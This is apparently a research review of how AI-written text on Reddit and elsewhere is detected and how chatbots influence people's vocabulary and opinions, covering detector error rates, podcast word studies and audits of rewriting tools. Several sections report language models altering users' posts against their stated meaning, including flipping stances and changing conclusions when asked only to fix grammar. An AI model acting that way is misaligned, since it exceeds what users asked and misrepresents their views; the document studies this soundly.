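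A text's score depends heavily on its length. If every word in a text is like this one and the writer's choices are on average 0.2 bits less surprising than expected, a 20-word text scores 1.1 and an 80-word text scores 2.2. Human posts on Reddit average about −0.1 with a standard deviation of about 1, so the shorter text would not stand out. The median comment in the r/politics study is about that short, at 21 words.

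Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested Fast-DetectGPT on text from four language models. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one. AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 0.966 for posts. For comments, it was 0.794 with GPT-4o and only 0.552 with GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, which is close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

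Good results on test sets can also mislead. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, made no mistakes on a curated set of texts that included Reddit posts. But Pangram flagged only 55.2% of 105 articles from websites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-generated.

False alarm rates vary with the writer and the language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI detector flagged 22.7% of human-written essays in Kazakh and another detector flagged 87.6% of 50-word excerpts. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. Some of those posts may have been AI-generated, so the difference may not come only from false alarms.

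### Below the 30th percentile

Wang and colleagues used an OpenAI detector that gives each comment a "human" score from 0 to 1. In the August version of the paper, comments below the 30th percentile of this score count as AI-assisted. This cut-off labels 30% of comments as AI-assisted regardless of how many really are. Three of the study's four three-month periods came before ChatGPT's release, so if the cut-off applies to the whole sample, most of the comments below it were probably written by humans.

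The January version instead describes the cut-off as a score of 30%. The median score is 0.165, so labelling everything below that cut-off as ChatGPT's would include more than half of all comments. The researchers report consistent results with cut-offs of 10% and 50%, but this consistency does little to support their findings if most of the comments below each cut-off are human.

The paper gives one example of a comment that is certainly AI text, because the commenter introduces it as "ChatGPT's take". Its human score is 0.13. A quarter of all the comments score below 0.009, so the detector rates many people's comments as more machine-like than this one. The 30th percentile is probably also well below 0.13, in which case the rule would class this comment as human-written.

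There is also little sign in the scores that ChatGPT's arrival changed the forum's text. The human score of occasional commenters rose by about 0.007 in the winter ChatGPT arrived, after rising by about 0.017 the winter before. It fell by 0.010 relative to the year before only because the earlier rise was larger.

### Correcting a measured share

Even a much better detector would make both kinds of error. If AI wrote 5% of a forum's 10,000 comments, a detector that catches 80% of AI comments and wrongly flags 2% of human ones would miss 100 AI comments and flag 190 human ones.

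| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comments | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Human comments | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| All comments | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 5.9% of comments, and people wrote about a third of these (190 of 590). Of the comments it labels human, about 1% (100 of 9,410) are AI-written. A moderator who banned everyone flagged would therefore ban many people who wrote their own comments, and some AI text would remain in a study limited to comments labeled human.

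If both error rates are known, a standard formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.059 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.05. The correction estimates the share of AI comments but doesn't identify them, and it depends heavily on the error rates. If the false-alarm rate were 3% instead of 2%, the same flagged share would imply that 3.8% of comments were AI. If it were 5.9%, there might be no AI text.

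Nearly anything an AI-text detector flags in writing from before ChatGPT is a mistake, so that writing can be used to estimate the detector's false alarm rate. Visokay, Pan and colleagues used this approach in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which covers 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They let the error rates differ by language, text length and type of website, and included the uncertainty about those rates in their results. They estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

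A forum can do the same with its own archive. If a detector catches 80% of AI text, and it flagged 30% of comments before ChatGPT and 30.5% after, the corrected share of AI text is 0.005 / (0.80 − 0.30), or 1%. But the result would be the same with no AI text if the detector's false-alarm rate rose by half a percentage point, perhaps because members had started discussing something new.

### How much of Reddit is AI text?

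Published estimates for Reddit differ widely, partly because studies measure different things. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran Fast-DetectGPT on nine million comments from 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024. They counted only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. The AI share on r/politics peaked at 1.28% in September 2023. It reached 6.33% on r/askscience and 8.46% on r/teenagers.

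These figures are conservative, and lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimated share. Some of the flagged comments may still be human. In r/teenagers, the detector flagged comments from before ChatGPT's release, many of them repetitive and without punctuation. The researchers suspect that older text generators produced them, but teenagers can also write repetitive comments unaided.

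La Cava and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 were AI-generated. For 2025, nss magazine's *Is Reddit the last truly social space?* quotes an estimate of 14.7% from Originality.ai, a company that sells detectors. Both estimates cover posts, so they are a poor guide to comments, which are far less likely than top-level posts to be AI-generated, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*.

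### Why did "human" comments become less toxic?

Compared with the previous year's change, toxicity on r/politics fell by 0.0022 among liberal-leaning people and 0.0017 among conservative-leaning people. The average was 0.173 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues equate this with moving a median comment to the least toxic 20% on its side, but the median toxicity is only 0.003, so again a tiny change passes many comments. It is a *d* of about 0.006. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 440,000 independent comments on each side, and both results were significant only at the 10% level. (They were clearer when the researchers averaged each person's comments by day.)

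Hostility, scored by a different program, fell by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504 (*d* of about 0.03). This result is statistically much stronger than the polarisation result and avoids its main problem, because the fall happened in the ChatGPT winter and the researchers had not chosen people for their hostility.

The fall could be a composition effect, caused only by polite AI comments lowering the average. To check this, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis using only comments classified as human-written, and both measures still fell. They suggest that AI-assisted comments made the forum more civil and that people adapted, but they also caution that text alone cannot show a change in anyone's attitudes.

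Undetected AI text could explain part of the fall in toxicity. If 1% of the comments counted as human were AI text with no toxicity, they would lower the average by 0.0017, about as much as the whole estimated effect. La Cava and colleagues found that AI comments in discussion forums expressed less conflict than human ones. But 1% hidden AI text is probably too high for the first three months of ChatGPT, even if the true share of AI text among long comments on r/politics was two or three times the measured peak of 1.28%, which came half a year later.

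Hidden AI text is a worse explanation for the change in hostility. If 1% of comments were hidden AI text, they would have to score about 0.1 to lower the average by 0.004, which is more than three standard deviations below the average comment.

Turnover is unlikely to explain the fall either, because the study compares each person's comments with that person's earlier ones. The same people could still have chosen calmer threads, or moderators could have removed more of their rude comments before the researchers collected the data.

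The midterm elections are the biggest problem. The human-only analysis has no comparison year. It compares comments after ChatGPT's release with those from September to November 2022, which includes the last ten weeks of a national campaign. The main analysis does have a comparison year, but there was no national election in autumn 2021, so subtracting that year does not remove the effect of a campaign ending. The researchers reported falsification tests for political slant but not for toxicity or hostility.

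Researchers could run the same analysis on the winter after the 2018 midterms, before ChatGPT existed. If hostility fell by a similar amount then, the election would be enough to explain the later drop. They could also check whether people became less hostile after receiving AI-assisted replies than after human ones, though that would need a more accurate detector of AI text.

The same people probably wrote slightly less hostile comments that winter, but the evidence that ChatGPT caused this is weak. In the naming game, planted members who made up a fifth of the group had little lasting effect on the others, so it would be surprising if AI text making up perhaps 1% of comments had changed the tone of a huge forum within three months.

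### A relative estimate from 149 communities

Ibrahim and Zaki wanted to know whether AI text was replacing people in forums where members ask for information, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport. Without labelling individual comments, they compared 24 of these forums with 90 hobby forums such as r/knitting. They also studied 35 forums for emotional support or idle curiosity.

The researchers took up to 100 comments per forum per month from 2021–22 and from 2024–25, and dropped any shorter than 200 characters. They then compared the change in each group's average detector score with the change in the hobby forums. If a detector always scores legal advice as slightly machine-like, that error is the same in both periods, so it cancels out.

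To convert scores into shares of AI text, the researchers had language models write replies to 300 real posts and measured how far these scored above human comments. For example, if AI text scores 2 units higher than human text on average, and the political forum's average score rises by 0.1 units more than the hobby forums' average, then AI's share rose by 5 percentage points more in the political forum.

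With Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, the estimated AI share of comments in information-seeking forums changed by −0.5 percentage points relative to hobby forums (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +2.2). Fast-DetectGPT gave a relative rise of 2 to 3 points for posts but a relative fall of 5.7 points for comments, so the results still depend on the choice of detector.

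If the AI text was as easy to detect as GPT-4o's, the Binoculars interval makes it unlikely that the increase in AI's share of comments was over 2.2 percentage points larger in information-seeking forums than in hobby forums. If it was as easy to detect as Claude Sonnet 4's, the limit is 3.7 points. A rise from zero to 15% in information-seeking forums and to 10% in hobby forums, a 5-point difference, would therefore be hard to reconcile with the data.

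But the relative estimate would be zero if the share of AI text rose from nothing to 10% in both groups, or to 30% in both, so the result is compatible with a large amount of AI text across Reddit. Fast-DetectGPT's average scores fell in every group, which doesn't suggest a large increase in AI text, but Ibrahim and Zaki decline to interpret the drop because changes in vocabulary could also lower the scores.

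The estimate could also miss comments written with models that neither detector reliably recognises, including DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. It is an average over 24 forums, so one of them could still have had a sharp rise. The study did not include r/politics, so it doesn't contradict the findings there.

Ibrahim and Zaki's use of fake dates is a useful model for studies like the one of r/politics. They counted posts and found that curiosity forums such as r/explainlikeimfive had lost 18.3% relative to hobby forums after ChatGPT's release, with a *p*-value of 0.002. They then repeated the calculation with 66 earlier dates in place of the release date and got almost the same average decline. The forums had been shrinking at that rate for years, so the researchers did not attribute the loss to ChatGPT.

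Averaging scores doesn't stop a detector from counting a change in people's writing as AI text. If members pick up a chatbot's habits and write more predictably, their comments will score as more machine-like even though they typed every word themselves.

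## Chatbot vocabulary in human speech: following words from AI to people

Speech can help distinguish people who have picked up a chatbot's habits from people who paste in its text, because few people read chatbot text aloud during a conversation. Researchers can therefore choose a word that AI systems overuse and check whether people start saying it more often in unscripted talk.

The best-known word for tracing chatbot influence on human speech is "delve". In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, revise scientific abstracts. This multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380.

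Such words have spread quickly in writing. Pew Research Center sampled 490,000 English web pages and found that words such as "pivotal" and "tapestry" rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 25.7 a year later. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, tracked the 20 words that a GPT model most overused in each language. In news writing, these words became 15.1% more common on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. But chatbots may have written or edited much of this text, so neither result shows that people's own vocabulary changed.

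### "Delve" in 824,634 podcast episodes

In the July 2026 version of their study, Yakura and colleagues analysed podcasts published between January 2017 and April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. They also trained a program to recognise spontaneous speech, using examples that listeners had rated based on the speakers' hesitations, fillers and corrections. The program was right about 90% of the time.

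To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control from other words instead of other communities. They chose 100 words that GPT models neither favoured nor avoided and whose use had changed in a similar way to that of "delve" over the previous six years. They left out the words closest in meaning, since people might say "delve" in place of those. The synthetic control consisted mainly of "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%).

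The table gives the use of "delve" relative to this control, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Podcasts | December 2023 to May 2024 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Mixed topics | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

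The early rise is clear only in science and technology, where speakers had probably read the most AI text. Yakura and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the 100 comparison words, treating it as if ChatGPT favoured it, and none diverged from its control as sharply as "delve" did.

Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 rose relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly fell. When the researchers replaced ChatGPT's release date with 28 earlier dates, the average effect for these words was close to zero. The study of r/politics failed a similar test.

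"Delve" also became more common in a set of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. This is weaker evidence of a change in speech, because academics often speak from notes and may have written them with a chatbot.

### The missing counterfactual

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared podcast speech from before 2022 with speech from 2023 to 2025. The 22.1 million words, split about evenly between the two periods, came from 17 podcasts, mostly on science and technology. The study tracked 20 words that earlier studies had linked to AI, along with 87 synonyms such as "explore" and "investigate".

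On average, the AI-associated words became about 23% more common. The synonyms rose 3%, which was not a significant change. Fourteen of the 20 AI-associated words rose, five of them significantly: "surpass" (+141%), "boast" (+140%), "strategically" (+88%), "align" (+37%) and "significant" (+17%). "Crucial" and "realm" fell significantly, by 25% and 18%. "Delve" rose 47%, close to the estimate from the larger study, but speakers said it only about 30 times before 2022 and 50 times afterwards, so chance could explain the rise.

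The 23% average gives a rare word such as "delve" almost as much weight as a common one such as "significant". Combined use of the 20 words rose from 214 to 223 per million, or 4%. Without "align", which Anderson and colleagues suspect rose partly because podcasters were discussing AI alignment, the rise is about 1%. People were saying several unusual words more often, but their speech changed very little overall.

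A change in the sample's makeup may also have affected the result. The researchers took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022, but Lex Fridman's episodes grew longer, and their share of the total words rose from 21% to 31%. If Fridman and his guests already used these words more than other speakers, the overall rate would rise even if nobody changed how they talk. Comparing rates within each podcast would avoid this problem.

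The two teams disagree about what caused the increase. Yakura and colleagues attribute it to ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues write that "there is no counterfactual" and that many of these words were already becoming more common, so people might have adopted them anyway. AI could also have amplified a trend that people started. Juzek also found increases in news writing that were slow at first and sharper after 2022.

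Synthetic controls partly address this objection because they account for each word's earlier trend. But a word that is catching on can still speed up on its own, and "dose" and "Mars" are comparable to "delve" only in the shape of their past usage curves. Still, so many words typical of ChatGPT are unlikely to have sped up by chance soon after its release and not at any of the earlier dates. ChatGPT is therefore the most likely cause of the rise in the group as a whole.

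The evidence for any single word is weaker. "Crucial" and "groundbreaking" rose relative to their controls in the larger study, but their raw frequency fell in the smaller one. Both results could be correct, since the studies covered different shows and periods, and a word that falls less than its control still rises relative to it. Someone tracking only "crucial" could still reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

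### Mugs and cups

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether talking to a chatbot can change a person's vocabulary. They had 496 people play a game in which they questioned a chatbot to work out which of six pictures it had been given. For each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the researchers randomly chose one word that the chatbot always used. After each round, participants described the picture aloud.

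Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, compared with 23% if the chatbot had used the synonym. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that a chatbot can change which words people use, at least for a few minutes. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a forum. Participants already knew both words, and they were describing the new pictures for an imagined future player, so they may have treated "mug" as the game's label. When they chose the word they preferred for a picture, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time (50% would mean no effect).

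### Why chatbots favour certain words

AI companies train chatbots partly on human ratings. People compare two answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind they prefer. If raters slightly prefer answers containing certain words, training could make the chatbot heavily overuse those words.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this idea with two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model, one from before this training and one from after. Both continued the same 9,853 medical abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. The later version had also been through other kinds of training, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of ratings.

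The researchers asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts similar in content and length, one of which contained more of the words that chatbots favour. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained. In 52.4% of these, the participant preferred the abstract with more of the chatbot words.

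This preference is less certain than the paper suggests. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between abstracts, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the result only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. The paper reports this analysis as highly significant, but its test compares the share with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%.

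OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives more direct evidence that rewards can produce a verbal habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. It traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin", and the habit also spread to answers without that personality.

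The episode shows how a small preference in training can become a habit that nobody intended. It doesn't show that ordinary raters like goblins, because OpenAI had designed this reward to encourage a particular style.

### Why tracers expire

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. "Goblin" would therefore have been usable as a tracer for only a few months, and publicity about the goblins may have led people to use the word.

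"Delve" lasted longer. Revision by GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of it appearing by about 380, but GPT-4o multiplied them by only 40, and GPT-5 reduced them to about 0.7 of the human level. In podcasts, the word peaked around mid-2024 and then declined. By then people had started to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI had made GPT-4o free.

In the mixed sample, use of the word fell 35% below its control, which suggests that some speakers were avoiding it. If people had merely stopped encountering it in ChatGPT's answers, its use should have drifted back to normal. However, a control built on data from before 2023 becomes less reliable by 2026. Avoidance is also a form of AI influence, and monitoring only for increases would miss it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than their controls.

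Tracers also depend on the model. Juzek ranked words by how strongly each model favoured them, then compared the rankings using a correlation on which 1 means identical order. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with a Claude model's but only 0.46 with a Gemini model's. An operator can also change the same model's habits through instructions. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) used a one-line instruction to cut a model's use of "not X, but Y" phrasing in Italian by between half and nearly three quarters.

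A monitor would therefore need a new list of tracers whenever an AI account's model or instructions changed. The old list would still be useful, because if members kept using a word for months after the account and other popular chatbots had dropped it, they would probably not be pasting it from new chatbot output.

### Choosing tracers for a forum

Changes in the use of rare words are hard to detect in a small community. If members of the home-repair forum used "delve" as often as the podcasters did, a researcher would need about 30 million words from each period, or 1.4 million comments at 21 words each, for an 80% chance of detecting a 47% rise. Pooling dozens of words would help, as would tracking habits that could appear in almost any reply.

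For example, an account might praise a question before answering it, concede a point before disagreeing, hedge with "it depends on your setup", or write every answer as numbered steps. To find its habits, a researcher could have the model answer several hundred questions posted before the account arrived and compare its answers with the members'. Choosing which habits to trace using half of the questions, then checking them on the other half, would remove differences due to chance.

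Comparisons of AI and human writing have to use the same kind of writing as the forum being studied. Boggia counted "not X, but Y" and similar constructions in English text by people and by three Claude models. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, the models used them 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 for people. Both differences are tentative because Boggia tested seven genres, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. But if the difference in informal answers is real, Claude's influence on a repair forum would make the construction rarer.

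Constructions are also harder to count than words. In a test on Italian text, 82% of the phrases that Boggia's program flagged in AI writing were genuine examples, compared with 17% in human writing. Suppose the program flags 100 phrases in a month of members' comments, and 17 are genuine. If members doubled their use of the construction, the count would rise only to 117, so people would need to check a sample by hand.

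If the account's operator cooperates, the researcher could create a better tracer by assigning words to the account. As in the experiment with mugs and cups, a program could pick one word at random from each of 50 harmless pairs, such as "spanner" and "wrench", for the account to use. If members moved towards the chosen words and away from the others, the account would be the likely cause. Text pasted from other chatbots couldn't easily explain the pattern, since those chatbots would be unlikely to favour the same random selection.

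### From words to values

Anderson and colleagues worry about what they call "seep-in", in which people absorb an AI system's vocabulary through repeated exposure and might absorb its political or social beliefs in the same way. Neither speech study measured anyone's beliefs.

Adopting a word takes almost no effort. Participants in the picture game could switch from "cup" to "mug" without changing their minds about anything, and most didn't notice the chatbot's choice of words. In the tangram experiment, AI agents that made up one-third of a group influenced its words more than its concepts. A forum member who picks up "nuanced" may still upvote the bluntest reply in every thread. Members could also learn to avoid "delve" because it sounds like AI, yet come to share a chatbot's view of what counts as a good answer.

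If the members who adopted the most tracers also came to prefer gentler replies, one change may not have caused the other. Those members may have liked the account's manner from the start and so read more of its comments.

Some tracers are closer to norms than others. Conceding a point before disagreeing is a way of treating people, so if members did it more often in their own writing, a descriptive norm would have changed. To find out whether they also approved of it, a researcher could show them pairs of replies that differ only in the concession and ask which they preferred.

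## AI tools that rewrite and explain posts: predicting the direction of influence

AI can influence a community without having an account there. LinkedIn offered to improve members' posts with a language model for more than two years before dropping the feature in 2026. On X, readers can ask the chatbot Grok to explain a post, and other sites put AI summaries above reviews or search results. A researcher can't track such a tool like a forum member, but can give it a few hundred test posts and see how it changes them. If most of the changes go in one direction, the researcher can look for a shift in the same direction in the community.

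### Rewriting posts on 13 topics

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve posts that people had written on Twitter, or to turn one-sentence arguments into posts. They told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

To measure stance, the researchers averaged the embeddings of human texts labelled "in favour" of a topic, did the same for those labelled "against", and checked which average a new text was closer to. Each score combines results from five embedding programs and runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The scores put 87% of the Twitter posts on the correct side, but only 82% of those about feminism. The tool's bias is the rewritten post's score minus the original's. For example, a Llama model turned a feminist post that scored 0.704 into one that scored 0.965, a shift of 0.26.

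The main analysis covers only rewrites that stayed on the original side, since few people would knowingly publish the opposite of what they meant. The researchers also counted the rewrites that changed sides, and the table gives the percentages for a small Google model and a newer OpenAI one.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against → for | Gemma 3 12B, for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for → against |
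|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Some of these flips are probably scoring errors, but others are clearly real. One model rewrote a sarcastic complaint about cracking ice, tagged "#climatechangehoax", as an earnest warning tagged "#ClimateAction".

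The models mostly agreed on direction. All nine flipped far more anti-feminist posts than feminist ones, and far more arguments for the death penalty than against it. But the share of anti-feminist posts flipped ranged from 17% to 61%, and on atheism, GPT-5.6 Luna flipped slightly more posts the other way. An audit therefore has to use the model that the community uses.

Asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute for auditing its rewrites. The stances in the models' own statements correlated at only 0.41 with the bias in their rewrites. For example, the models wrote statements supporting atheism but tended to shift other people's posts against it.

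Some of this bias may not be political. Among posts that stayed on the same side of an issue after rewriting, Gemma's versions moved towards "in favour" on every Twitter topic except atheism, and so became more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A model that makes posts more upbeat could produce this pattern if the scoring programs treat an upbeat tone as support. To check that their scores respond to politics, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to support conservative views, and its rewrites became more favourable to Trump and less favourable to Clinton. They also recommend repeating the audit with human judges.

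### More extreme or more neutral?

People can correct a rewrite before they post it, but they often don't. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs about political proposals, then edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know AI was involved rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

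If members of a forum used AI in this way, both sides of an argument would seem to become more extreme. The average stance might stay the same while the spread grew, so a monitor that tracked only the average would miss the change.

The essay study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) suggests influence in the opposite direction. The researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly selected 55 of them to be allowed to use GPT-4o-mini. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for instance, would become about 51%.

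Access to the model was assigned at random, but people chose how much to use it. Those with no strong view on money may have been the most willing to let the model write, and might have been neutral anyway. Random assignment supports comparing all 55 people who had access with the group without AI. If the light users were no more neutral than that group, the increase across all 55 would be only about 34%.

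The two studies can both be right, because Röttger and colleagues gave the chatbots each writer's position, while heavy users in the essay study could let the model answer an open question. On r/politics, replies classed as AI-assisted echoed the post they answered. The direction of influence depends on what people ask the tool to do, so an audit should use the tool as members do.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The students had revised the same essays after feedback from an expert, which the models also received. The students' revisions were small and changed the essays' meaning in different directions, while the models' revisions were larger and moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars. Some of the models' revisions changed an essay's conclusion even when the researchers had asked only for grammar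 corrections. Comparing the models' revisions with the students' is better than comparing them with the originals alone, because people may also sharpen their opinions when they revise.

### One instruction in Grok's "Explain this post"

Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature using the instructions X publishes for it. They asked Grok to explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, five times each. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. Another language model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

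When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated explanations of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

This gap alone doesn't prove that the tool is biased. The pro-life posts may have made more factual claims that Grok could back up, or GPT-5.4 may have misjudged one side more than the other. So the researchers removed X's four guidelines one at a time and repeated the test with the same posts and judge. One guideline was to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective ("based" is slang for boldly unconventional). Including it widened the gap by 20 points (11 to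 28). Without it, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

That is strong evidence that a single line of instructions caused most of the imbalance, at least for these posts from 2016. The finding also means two AI tools can push discussion of the same topic in opposite directions, since the models that rewrote posts mostly leaned pro-choice. The audit did not test whether Grok's explanations changed readers' minds.

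### Summaries above a thread

*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on simulated social media. AI summaries raised the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic or negative. The summaries also reduced engagement with the threads and made comments more similar in meaning to the summaries.

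The fall in engagement makes the rise in quality harder to interpret. If a summary satisfies casual readers and they don't comment, the remaining comments could be better on average even if nobody writes better than before. Likewise, a comment may resemble the summary because its writer adopted the summary's view, or just because the writer stayed on topic.

A forum could test whether AI summaries influence comments by having the AI generate a summary of every thread but displaying it on only a random half. The other half would show how much comments resemble a summary just because both are about the same topic. Any extra resemblance in threads that displayed the summary would be its effect.

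Summaries can also change opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on debated issues, and those who also saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its stance than those who saw none. The form of the summary also matters. In *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 144 people, written summaries made polarised threads look balanced, while conformity increased when people saw the percentage of commenters who agreed. A percentage shows readers directly what others approve of, so it may affect an injunctive norm more quickly than a change in wording would.

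### From one post to a whole network

A tool's effect on a single post may be small, but people also respond to one another's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this by adding an AI tool to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of how opinions spread:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ × xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, from 0 to 1, and xᵢ(0) is their starting opinion. Their stubbornness, λᵢ, is the weight they give to that starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, and f is what the tool does to an opinion before others read it.

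Suppose everyone starts at 0.40 and has a stubbornness of 0.3, and the tool moves each opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.80. An opinion of 0.40 then reads as 0.44. After one step, everyone's opinion is

0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.428.

People's opinions are now at 0.428. The tool shifts their posts to about 0.465, and opinions move to 0.446 in the next step. Opinions eventually settle at about 0.476, a total shift of 0.076, which is 1.9 times the 0.04 by which the tool changed the first posts.

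If everyone is equally stubborn and attention is evenly balanced across the network, this multiplier is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × s),

where s is the fraction of the way that the tool moves an opinion (0.1 in the example). With a stubbornness of 0.1 the multiplier is 4.7, but with 0.6 it is only 0.6, so a stubborn community would dampen the bias.

The researchers then ran the model on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the changes Gemma had made to posts. When 60% of users edited their posts through the tool, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the initial bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the tool favoured the smaller side.

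The researchers measured the models' edits and took the connections between users from real data, but they chose the users' starting opinions and stubbornness and simulated every change of opinion. The 8.9 figure is therefore a reason to look for amplification, not a forecast of how far a forum would move.

The simulation assumes that readers respond to edited posts, and Röttger and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than the same writers' own paragraphs. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had most distorted how the writer came across, and was not statistically significant where there was little distortion. Readers saw each paragraph only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether such shifts build up.

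Heavy use of AI is realistic on some sites. He, Wallis and Rathje (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, cite an estimate that AI generated more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts. They also found that AI-assisted posts were associated with more engagement. If AI assistance causes the higher engagement, edited posts would reach more people than the simulation assumes.

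The model also predicts that once the tool is gone, people will drift back to where they would have been without it, because in the model they never let go of their first opinion. In the naming game's memory model, by contrast, a convention that everyone has adopted survives after the planted members leave. A forum could help show which model is closer to the truth by switching off a rewriting tool for a few months.

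### Predicting the drift before looking for it

Anyone who checks enough measures of a forum will find one that seems to have drifted. Even if nothing has changed, testing 20 independent measures at the usual 5% threshold gives a 64% chance of at least one significant result. A researcher can then easily think of a reason why AI might have caused that apparent change.

An audit largely prevents researchers from choosing predictions to fit the results. Before looking at recent posts, they would run several hundred posts from the forum's archive through the actual tool with its actual instructions, and write down which way each topic should move. If ten topics were independently and equally likely to drift either way, the chance of predicting at least nine correctly would be about 1%.

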